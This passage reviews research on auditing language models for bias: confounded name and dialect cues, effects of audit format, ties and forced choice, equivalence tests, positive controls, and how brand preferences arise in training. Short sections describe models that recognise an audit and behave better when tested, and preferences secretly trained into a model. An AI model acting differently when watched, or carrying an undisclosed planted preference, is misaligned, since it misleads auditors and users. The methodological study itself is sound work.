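B stands for the respondent's background beliefs, which cover everything relevant except the attribute under test. If the two versions lead to different background beliefs, the effect of the wording may differ from the effect of the attribute, even in direction.

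Their main example was a survey of 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was not. They then said whether they would support an attack and answered questions about ten other features of the country, such as its religion and wealth. Most of these questions were about the country ten years earlier, so its present government could not have affected the answers. Researchers call such questions placebo tests because they are used to check for an effect where there should be none.

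The word "democracy" changed beliefs about all ten features. Respondents thought a democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Any of these beliefs could make someone less willing to attack it.

Dafoe and colleagues then tried three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the situation in general terms made little difference. Describing the country's alliances, trade and military strength made beliefs about those features and closely related ones more similar, but not beliefs about race, religion or oil. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided the type of government. A gunman shot the president of a fragile democracy. If the president died, the army took power, and if the president survived, the country stayed democratic. This greatly reduced most differences in background beliefs. Under all the designs, people were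 less willing to attack a democracy, so a failure of information equivalence doesn't always overturn a result.

Some shopping cues could also depend on chance. For example, a user could say that their employer held a raffle for $50 vouchers and that they did or did not win one. Winning is much weaker evidence about someone's income and habits than having $50 to spare, but it may still convey some information. In a similar experiment about a lottery for childcare places, winners and losers formed somewhat different beliefs about the employer, possibly because winning suggested that there were many places.

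Race is harder to test in this way, because it is hard to imagine an event that randomly assigns someone a race and changes nothing else about them. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study by Christopher DeSante in which Americans considered a welfare applicant called Emily or Latoya. DeSante had added an assessment of the applicant's quality as a worker, to separate hostility towards Black people from beliefs about who works hard. With the assessment, respondents' beliefs about the two applicants' work history and criminal record became more similar. But respondents still had different beliefs about how likely each applicant was to have grown up poor or to have another child soon, so hostility was not the only possible explanation for the remaining gap.

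### What a model assumes when a price changes

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found the same problem in language models used to simulate shoppers. They tested 40 best-selling grocery and household products, such as Coca-Cola and Bounty paper towels, at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o mini each question 50 times for each product and price.

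The researchers first asked the model to fill in facts about the shopping trip. When they raised a product's price, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase of it and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These guesses are sensible, since a high price in a real shop often means that similar products are expensive too, but they mean that the experiment changes more than the price.

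They then asked the model whether the customer would buy the product, and put the same question to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell. This pattern remained when the researchers left out the price of zero, which a model might treat as a trick.

The inferred traits could help explain the curve. If a half-price carton of milk leads the model to infer that the milk will soon expire, the simulated customer may be less likely to buy it. If a higher price leads the model to infer that other brands' prices have also risen, the carton will seem less overpriced than it should. Gui and Toubia did not measure how much of the error came from each inference, but their results show how an auditor could misread a price test. If a model buys more at a higher price, the auditor may conclude that it ignores the customer's interest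 in saving money, when it has actually inferred that the cheaper product is worse.

### Why stating more facts can backfire

Stating the facts that a model would otherwise guess can reduce errors but also introduce new ones. When Gui and Toubia gave the model 500 customer profiles per product, with details such as age, income and household size, its demand curve became more realistic but was still wrong. For Coca-Cola, they also stated that a competing brand cost $8.26, the same as Coca-Cola's regular price. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less and never when it cost more. The model no longer had to guess the competitor's price, but it gave that price far too much weight. Many real shoppers don't check the other price, and some simply prefer Coca-Cola.

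In a further test, Gui and Toubia found that more facts can make the answers worse. They predicted the choices of real survey participants from a growing list of facts about each person, and measured the average error in the predicted purchase rate for each product and price.

| Facts about each person | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 22.5 points |
| Plus a score for how readily the person spends money | 9.7 points |
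| 25 facts, including attitudes to risk and financial knowledge | 20.3 points |
| 30 facts, including personality | 19.3 points |

The spending score is closely related to whether someone buys a product, and adding it more than halved the error. Most of the later additions made the predictions worse. The researchers suggest that the model gave too much weight to traits that people hardly consider when they shop, although it may also have handled a long list poorly.

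A team at Google DeepMind found that controls can make the two versions of a prompt less comparable. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, studied simulated users who began with the same stated age and sex. In one test, the users read a leading statement before a survey question. In another, an assistant praised or criticized a book or film before asking whether they would try it. The researchers also asked about traits that the conversation could not have changed, such as race and citizenship, much as Dafoe and colleagues had done with their placebo tests. They measured the difference between the two versions as a total variation distance:

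distance = ½ × sum of |share giving an answer in version 1 − share giving it in version 0|

If 60% of simulated users are liberal after one statement and 45% after the other, with the rest conservative, the distance is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15 points. If real people were randomly assigned to the two statements, the distance should be close to zero. The models showed substantial distances in most of the tests, so comparing the two versions in effect meant comparing different people. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

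In the survey test, adding the user's region, income, education and marital status increased the distance in several models. The distance fell when the researchers added religion and then answers to questions closely related to the survey topic. In the conversations about books and films, the added facts helped some models but had little effect on others. A small distance does not prove that the users are comparable, because the auditor may have asked about the wrong traits.

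Telling a model to assume nothing stops a cue from affecting its choices even less reliably than stating a fact does. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five open models choose between products for simulated users who liked or disliked risk. The users' attitude to risk affected even the colour the models chose for a phone case. When the prompt stated a colour preference, attitude to risk changed the colour choice by more than 15 points in at most 3.6% of scenarios. When the prompt said the user had no particular preference, changes that large occurred in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model.

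The models often reported correctly that the user had no preference, so asking them whether the user had one would not have revealed the problem. Adding "I have no favourite brand" to both prompts in an audit may therefore not stop a cue from changing which brand the model infers the user would like. Adding "I prefer Sony" probably would, but it would leave little to audit.

### Should an audit reveal its design?

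Gui and Toubia trace their problem to an ambiguity in the question. Asking whether a customer would buy milk at $6 can mean either of two things:

P(purchase | do(price = $6)): how often customers buy if someone sets the price to $6 and changes nothing else

P(purchase | price = $6): how often customers buy in the places and at the times where milk costs $6

The answers differ because milk may cost $6 mainly in expensive shops or cities. A better model can't solve this, because one answer to an ambiguous prompt can't be right for both questions. Gui and Toubia therefore recommend describing the experiment in the prompt. They tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw.

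This reduced the prediction error in every GPT model the researchers tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 points, which is still large. Training the model on the survey answers helped much more, reducing the error on new types of product to 13 points when the prompts hid the design and 11 points when they revealed it. Adding irrelevant Amazon purchase records to the training data raised these errors to 23 and 12 points, so revealing the design also made the model less sensitive to irrelevant data.

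However, the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may have come from the new role, so this test of the remedy has the same confounding problem that the remedy is meant to solve.

Telling the model about the randomization also suits a simulation better than a bias audit. Gui and Toubia want to predict how people would react to a random price, so the model needs to know that the price is random. An auditor wants to know how an assistant treats ordinary customers, who would never say that a researcher picked their name at random. Including that information in the audit prompt gives the model a reason not to infer a budget from the name, so the 6 points in the invented example might disappear from the results while real customers still experienced them.

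A model that knows it is being tested may also behave better than usual. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports that models nearly always recognize an audit when its purpose is obvious, so an auditor who explains the design can no longer observe ordinary behaviour. Running the audit both with and without the explanation could still be informative. If the gap stays the same, neither learning that the name was random nor knowing about the test made much difference. If the gap shrinks, the auditor cannot tell which one caused it.

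### Four ways to signal the same group

To draw a conclusion about a group rather than a few names, an auditor can signal the group in several ways and check whether the results agree. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues did this for Black and White users and for men and women in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, which used 14.8 million prompts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 whether a user should see a doctor, what salary to request and whether someone had broken the law. They chose questions whose right answers did not depend on race or gender.

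They signalled race in four ways. The first two used a memory note that either gave the user's first name or stated their race, as in "User is a Black male". In the third, they placed earlier chatbot conversations by a real person from the group before the question. In the fourth, they rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, and a native speaker checked the wording.

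For every question, the researchers calculated how much each cue changed the answer compared with a prompt without a cue. They then correlated these changes across questions. A correlation of 1 means two cues changed the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means their patterns were unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different sources, same race | 0.92 |
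| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and the other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and the other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White versions of the same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The last row is the most important for an audit because it shows that the kind of cue mattered more than the group it was meant to signal. Black-associated and White-associated names changed the answers in almost the same pattern, while a Black-associated name and the dialect meant to signal the same group had much less similar effects.

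The exact correlations are somewhat uncertain. Every comparison subtracts the same answers to the prompts without a cue, so random variation in those answers makes all the patterns look more alike. The dialect correlation, however, may be too low, because each question had only one dialect version, which leaves more noise than averaging over the hundreds of versions with names.

The group that the models appeared to favour also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, Black users appeared to get higher salaries or more "yes" answers than White users with at least one cue, while the opposite appeared true with another. Results for men and women also reversed in eight of the nine combinations. An audit with only one cue would have produced a different result from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

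Many of these reversals involved small differences. Depending on the cue, GPT-5.2 recommended salaries to Black users that were between 0.1% lower and 1.8% higher than those for White users. An auditor could reasonably conclude that most of that range shows no important bias. The differences were larger with OLMo 2, which recommended salaries to Black users that were between 8% lower and 0.6% higher.

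### What each cue carries

Tonneau and colleagues tried to find out why different cues gave different results. In a separate test, they showed the models the same prompts and asked for the user's race. The table shows how often each model identified a user as Black when the prompt contained a cue for a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99% | 65% | 99% |
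| Dialect | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Names, three lists | 5% to 11% | 0% | 9% to 36% |
| Earlier conversations | 2% or less | 0% | 0.2% |

A name audit that finds no racial gap may therefore show only that the model did not associate the names with a race. A gap can also appear without any sign that the model recognized the group. OLMo 2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet the dialect lowered its salary figures by 8%. Something else about the wording, such as its grammar or informality, may have caused that gap, so the wording is a confound for a claim about race. Users who write in the dialect still get the lower figure, whatever the cause.

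The cues differed in many other ways. A plain question averaged 42 words, while one with earlier conversations averaged 182 or 288, depending on the source, and was about five school grades harder to read. In a regression that compared versions of the same question, GPT-5.2 recommended about $254 less in salary for each additional grade of reading difficulty, so five grades would lower the recommendation by about $1,270, whoever the user was. The recommendation was $1,239 higher when the model had identified the user as Black instead of White, but only $238 higher when the cue was meant to signal a Black user instead of a White one. The $1,239 difference was not statistically significant in a second analysis, but across the models the inferred race usually predicted the answer better than the intended race.

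Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each, and checking what else each cue conveys before drawing a conclusion about a group. It also helps to compare a cue with a change that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed some of a model's answers, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed about as many. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender could therefore have been sensitivity to any new wording.

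That comparison counts how many answers changed but ignores the direction of the change. If paraphrasing turns 10 answers in 100 from "yes" to "no" and another 10 from "no" to "yes", the rate of "yes" answers stays the same. If changing the patient from a man to a woman turns 20 answers from "yes" to "no" and none the other way, the rate falls by 20 points. Both changes affect 20 answers, but only the second puts one group at a disadvantage.

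## How can the format of an audit create or hide a bias?

An auditor can ask a model to rate applicants one at a time, rank several side by side or divide money among them. The format determines how a model can favour one applicant over another and whether it can avoid doing so. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that the same models favoured ethnic minorities in one format and penalised some of those groups in another.

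### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk wrote 75 template appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns. Adding names that signalled four racial groups and two genders produced 600 appeals. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked the appeals within bundles of two to five, and divided $10,000 among those in each bundle.

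When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below White claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below, but the interval just includes zero, and Black claimants showed no difference. Only Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage to a disadvantage, and both effects were small.

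Some bundles were transparent, meaning that the appeals were identical except for the names. In others, Lukk disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story. The table shows how four disguised bundles fit together.

| Bundle | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
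| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Across the bundles, each group is paired with each story once and appears in each position once, so a moving story or a good position can't favour one group overall. No single bundle looks like a test of race.

Disguising the bundles greatly changed how models divided money. The median model always gave every claimant the same amount in transparent bundles, but in disguised bundles it did so only 2% of the time when race varied and 28% when gender varied. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that audits with near-identical applications understate the disparities a model would produce in ordinary use.

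The increase is probably smaller than it looks. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so chance differences between groups don't cancel out. Such differences can arise when models give different amounts to different stories, but hardly at all when models give everyone the same amount.

### Does the reversal occur in hiring, lending and triage?

Vohra and Ravikiran, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, where staff decide which patients to see first. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. Unlike Lukk's ranking prompt, theirs allowed ties.

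| Bundle | What differs between the four applications | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, race | Only the name, one from each racial group | The usual paired comparison |
| Matched, irrelevant detail | A hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | Checks whether ties are specific to race |
| Disguised | Race and the quality of the application | Estimates the racial gap when the test is less obvious |
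| Placebo | Quality only, with names from one group divided into made-up groups | Shows how large a gap can appear by chance |

The researchers planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in three fields and three formats. If no model had any bias, about two of the 36 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings, and none of the contrasts was significant after it.

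The ratings still partly reproduced Lukk's result. Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the published advantage, and Black loan applicants scored 0.045 points higher. Both intervals excluded zero before the correction. In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points.

The first estimate for hiring rankings was too imprecise to rule out a gap of the size Lukk reported. Black and White applicants differed by 0.03 positions, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20. Vohra and Ravikiran then added 600 disguised bundles to the original 150, and the pooled estimate was 0.008 positions, with an interval from −0.044 to 0.060.

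### How small is a gap that an audit fails to find?

A non-significant result does not show that a gap is zero, or even small. To show that it is small, an auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and tests whether the data exclude anything larger. This is an equivalence test. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at Lukk's published effects, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The test succeeds if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. For hiring rankings, the far end of that interval is:

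0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 positions

Here 0.027 is the standard error, which measures the estimate's imprecision, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a 90% interval. Since 0.052 is less than 0.067, the data exclude a penalty of the published size. With only the original 150 bundles, the bound was 0.174, which is too large to exclude it. The rating bound for hiring was 0.084 points, just inside its margin.

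The researchers could not rule out a ranking penalty of the published size in lending or triage. The smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times the published penalty.

Even the hiring result tests Lukk's finding only indirectly. The equivalence margin comes from Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants, but the test compared Black applicants with White ones, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The newer study also allowed ties. It therefore shows that Black job applicants did not face a penalty of this size under those conditions, but it does not refute Lukk's finding about charitable aid. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both estimates were in the same direction as the published effects, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

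An equivalence result also depends heavily on the margin, which is the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, compared the average gender bias of American and Chinese models on a scale from −1 to 1. The two groups were equivalent with a margin of 0.1 but not with 0.08.

### Why a null result needs a positive control

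An audit can find no gap because the model is unbiased, because there are too few trials, or because the format prevents a bias from showing. For example, the models tied every matched bundle, so those bundles could not have revealed a racial preference of any size. An auditor can test whether an audit is able to detect a bias by inserting one of known size, called a positive control.

Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of four sizes in the disguised triage rankings and ran their analysis on them.

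| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger gaps. Its estimates of the smaller gaps were close to the true values, but their intervals include zero, and the disputed penalty of 0.067 lies between those smaller gaps. The control shows that the audit would have detected a large bias in triage, but not one of the disputed size. The researchers planted the gaps in the rankings, not in a model, so the control tests the statistics but not whether the prompts would bring out a model's actual bias.

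Guey and colleagues ran ten bias tests on ten leading models, and the tests agreed no better than chance about which models were more biased. To check whether the models were too similar to rank, the researchers added six older or smaller ones. Some tests then gave more consistent results. For one, the correlation between rankings based on two halves of its questions rose from 0.39 to 0.71. But the tests still disagreed with each other, which suggests that they measure different things. This check did not include the two most reliable tests.

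The direction of bias also differed by format. When models had to choose between equal job candidates, they mostly picked women, and they picked the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions. When they wrote free-form descriptions of people, they followed male stereotypes about occupations. Lukk's specific reversal may not extend to hiring, but these results are independent evidence that format can change the direction of a measured bias.

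### How a forced choice turns into apparent discrimination

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested what happens when a model cannot declare a tie. They wrote 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney and varied only a section called "Additional Information", which could suggest that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine open models made 41,717 résumé comparisons.

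When Chen and Xiao compared non-Anglo applicants with Anglo ones and prohibited ties, they found a selection ratio (one group's selection rate divided by another's) of 0.39. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs and the disparity disappeared, so Chen and Xiao attribute it to the format.

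If two résumés are equally good, the accurate answer is a tie. If the audit requires the model to pick one, the model may decide by something irrelevant, such as which résumé comes first. The audit then records this as a preference for that candidate. If the irrelevant feature is more common in one group, the result looks like discrimination.

Suppose a model always picks the first résumé, and the Anglo applicant comes first in 72 of 100 comparisons. The other applicants win 28 times, so their selection ratio is 28 ÷ 72, or 0.39, even though ethnicity had no effect on the model's choices. Showing every pair in both orders would correct this, but only if the auditor keeps all the answers. Suppose another model picks the first résumé in both orders for 93 of 100 pairs, always picks the Anglo applicant in five and always picks the other applicant in two. Across all 200 choices, the ratio is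 97 ÷ 103, or 0.94. If the auditor discards the 93 pairs in which the chosen applicant changed with the order, the ratio falls to 2 ÷ 5, or 0.40, based on only seven pairs.

Missing text can have the same effect. Chen and Xiao also paired résumés with copies that lacked the additional section. When forced to choose, the models preferred the longer version 64.8% of the time when the section was ethnically neutral and 58.8% to 63.4% of the time when it suggested one of the five backgrounds, including Anglo. If one group's résumés had the neutral section and another's had none, the second group's selection ratio would be 35.2 ÷ 64.8, or 0.54. This could happen if an employer deleted paragraphs that reveal an applicant's background.

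Candidate labels can also create an apparent bias. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) replaced names with "Candidate A" for men and "Candidate B" for women. Several models slightly preferred Candidate A, which would have looked like a bias towards men. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the models chose men and women equally often.

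An audit can create a false gap even when it doesn't force a choice. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. The schedule had paired each application with only some of the names, and the Black names were assigned to weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01 points.

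However, some gaps under forced choice are real. Rozado had 22 older models choose between pairs of CVs, then swapped the male and female names and asked again. Each CV carried both a male and a female name, so its content could not explain why the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, the gender gap was negligible. A side-by-side comparison can therefore reveal a preference that single ratings miss, but it can also make one appear where none exists. To help tell the two apart, an auditor can swap everything else and check whether the preference still follows the group.

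### What a tie can and cannot show

Lukk considers three explanations for the equal payments in transparent bundles. The models may have recognised an audit, reacted to a prompt that resembled bias tests in their training, or given the right answer. Equal treatment is reasonable when appeals differ only in a name. Lukk argues that the behaviour is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when appeals differed in the cause of the need. But the cause, unlike a name, gives a model a reason to treat claimants differently.

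The bundles that varied a hobby or neighbourhood are a better comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models tied 100% of these, as they did when race varied, but none of the disguised or placebo bundles. Ties therefore show neither that models have a hidden racial preference nor that they lack one, since a preference too weak to separate identical applications might still affect a close decision between applications that differ.

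A model can also have a preference even if it usually declines to choose. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two people should receive an advantage, such as a job. With only two options, Llama 3.1 70B favoured women by 77 percentage points. When the researchers added "Prefer not to answer", the model chose it 92% of the time but still favoured women by 33 points in the remaining answers. This is evidence of a preference, but it would change few outcomes, because a 33-point gap in 8% of answers is less than 3 points overall.

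A model's probabilities can reveal a leaning that its final answer hides. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested Jev, the model from the price audit that scores options instead of writing text. Jev declined to choose on 99.5% of questions where the facts did not settle the answer. But on a question about whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it assigned 64% probability to "can't answer", 36% to the judge and 0% to the cook. An audit that recorded only final answers would count this as neutral, because "can't answer" was the most probable option.

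The position of the neutral option can matter too. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), moving the "unknown" option made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of questions, although its average abstention rate barely changed.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. Mozo Quesada and colleagues showed models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it appeared to identify the stereotypical sentence in 100% of pairs when that sentence came first and 0.5% when it came second. An auditor who used only one order would have reported an extreme bias or none at all. gpt-oss-20B identified the stereotypical sentence about 81% to 83% of the time in either order.

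In tests by Guey and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time it was asked to choose between a man and a woman for a job. They recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome, because counting them as neutral would record a bias of zero when the model had only declined to answer.

### Do models recognise that they are being tested?

If models behave better when they recognise an audit, the results won't reflect ordinary use. In a new conversation, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and in the other, it answered in its own words. The table shows how often the models described each kind of bundle as a fairness or bias test.

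| Bundle | Chosen from a list | In the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, race | 100% | 89% |
| Matched, irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The list made recognition look far more common than it probably was. Placebo bundles contain no racial contrast, so the 74% are all false alarms, and the rate for disguised bundles was no higher, at 70%. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option apparently led the models to choose it. The open question may miss some recognition, because the researchers searched the answers for keywords and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Still, both versions indicate that models easily recognise matched bundles as tests, even when only a hobby differs.

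The models tied the applications in every matched bundle and usually recognised the bundle as a test. But the applications were also nearly identical, so the experiment can't show whether the models tied them because they recognised a test or because they had no reason to rank one above another.

A model that seems to recognize a test may be reacting to the style of the prompt. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to tell tests from ordinary use, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on a standard set of conversations, but 0.508 on a set where both tests and ordinary requests could be written in benchmark style. Much of its apparent awareness was probably sensitivity to format.

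### What carries over to product recommendations

None of these studies tested products, but shopping audits often force a choice too, including the price audit. There, the product with a note about a serial number won nearly every trial at equal prices, but the note was only breaking a tie, much as the extra section did in the résumés. A hiring audit could expose such tie-breakers by varying years of experience, as the price audit did by raising the price.

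A forced choice is often realistic in shopping, because a user who asks for headphones usually wants a specific recommendation, and an agent that buys them has to pick a pair. If list order decides between equal products, the seller listed first gains sales, but an auditor would be wrong to call this a preference for that seller's brand.

Disguised bundles should be easy to adapt to product recommendations. Brand would replace race, and price and ratings would replace application quality. Conjoint experiments already vary product attributes in a similar way. Tests have yet to show how often models would declare a tie between two nearly identical products if allowed to, or whether they would recognise a brand comparison as a test. The near-universal ties in hiring are a poor guide, because developers may have trained models to be careful about race and gender but not about brands.

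Testing cues about the user needs a different design. An assistant normally serves one customer at a time, so an auditor should compare separate conversations instead of asking a model to rank customers side by side. As a positive control, the auditor could instruct the model to recommend one brand more often to customers who mention a treat. This would test the prompts as well as the analysis, unlike adding a gap to the results afterwards.

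## How do learnt, paid and planted brand preferences differ, and how are they detected?

An assistant may keep recommending one brand because it learnt the preference in ordinary training, because the company that runs the assistant earns money from the brand, or because someone secretly trained the preference into the model. All three causes can produce the same recommendation, and detecting each one requires a different comparison.

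| | Learnt preference | Paid preference | Planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it arises | Ordinary training, without anyone choosing the brand | A seller pays the operator to promote the brand | Someone deliberately trains it into the model without disclosing it |
| Where it is | The model's parameters | Usually the operator's instructions | The model's parameters |
| Useful comparison | The model before and after each stage of training | The same model with a different sponsor, or none | The suspect model and the original model behind it |

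Learnt and planted preferences are both stored in a model's parameters, so only the model's history distinguishes them. The categories can overlap, since a seller could pay a developer to plant a preference.

### Where in training does a preference appear?

Most language models answer "Nike" when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but "Brooks" when asked to recommend one. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared four kinds of request across 102 models and 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers.

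| Request | Categories in which the most common brand changed | Answers that matched the brand the model usually names |
|---|---|---|
| "Name a running shoe brand" | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| "Choose a running shoe brand" | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?" | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| The same, followed by "Which one would you pick?" | 26 of 42 | 31% |

When the verb in the prompt changed, models from different companies mostly switched to the same new brand. They switched from Delta to Singapore Airlines, from Chrome to Firefox and from WhatsApp to Signal. An audit of standing preferences can therefore find a different favourite depending on the verb it uses.

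To find out where these picks come from, Parikh studied three open models whose developer publishes a version after each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it receives pairs of answers, one marked as better, and learns to make the better one more likely. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that score well.

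Parikh gave each version a short list that included the brand models usually name and the brand they usually pick, then measured how probable the picked brand was relative to the named one. In Tulu 3 8B, this share was 54% after pretraining, 58% after supervised fine-tuning, 69% after preference optimization and 68% after reinforcement learning. In two OLMo models, preference optimization raised it by 24 and 16 percentage points.

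Pretraining had already linked some of the picked brands with advice. The pretrained version of Tulu completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Preference optimization then strengthened the kind of association that the recommendation prompt had revealed.

The training data contained almost no examples that could have taught these picks directly. Parikh searched 260,000 answer pairs used to train OLMo 3, looking for requests for advice in the 26 categories where the brand changed. Across all these requests, the better answer named the picked brand three times and the worse answer named it once. The same training changed choices unrelated to brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% after pretraining to 67% after preference optimization, while ketchup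 fell from 72% to 6%.

Parikh suspects that the preferences come from other models that rated the answers in the training data. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu, and preference optimization moved Tulu's picks towards the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). This is suggestive, but Parikh had to query a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data.

The evidence about the stage of training is also less clear than the probabilities suggest. When OLMo 3 7B wrote out its answers, its picks changed during reinforcement learning, not preference optimization. All three models come from one developer and share much of their training recipe, so other developers' models may acquire their preferences differently. A developer could check this by repeating the test on intermediate versions of its own models.

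Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers about which AI assistant to use, while other companies' models named it in 15%, which looks like self-interest. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. A model may favour its own developer simply because it learnt a lot about itself in training, so a company that benefits from a preference did not necessarily plant it.

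### How much is a familiar name worth?

The size of a learnt preference depends on what else distinguishes the products. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When the ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions were identical, the models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance.

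This dominance almost disappeared when an invented brand had the better specifications, with the models choosing the real brand in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials. Chu and Hou then varied the size of the advantage and estimated that the invented brand would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews.

The models differed widely from those averages. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, it won 92% of trials with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. The familiar name therefore influenced Claude's choices more than the average suggests.

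Chu and Hou also report that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, while ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied the products. If half the products on a list have terrible ratings, ratings will explain most of the ranking. On a real list of ten well-reviewed moisturisers, the same preference for familiar names would explain more of the ranking.

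A seller's claim could also outweigh the preference. An invented brand won 73% of trials when its description cited clinical evidence or a similar authority, compared with about 4% without the claim. Chu and Hou had fabricated the evidence, and citing it had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars. The advantage depended on the claim being rare. When one of nine invented brands made it, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 20%, but when all nine did, the real brand's share recovered to 94%. The claims no longer distinguished one invented brand from another, so the choice again depended on the familiar name.

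Real product pages contain much more information than these lists. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) had four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity Sonar and DeepSeek v3.2) rank five full product pages for each of 24 shopping questions from the Italian market. The researchers changed the names on one page and kept every other word the same.

| Names on the page | Effect on its rank |
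|---|---|
| Real brand and product, compared with an invented brand and product | 0.44 positions better |
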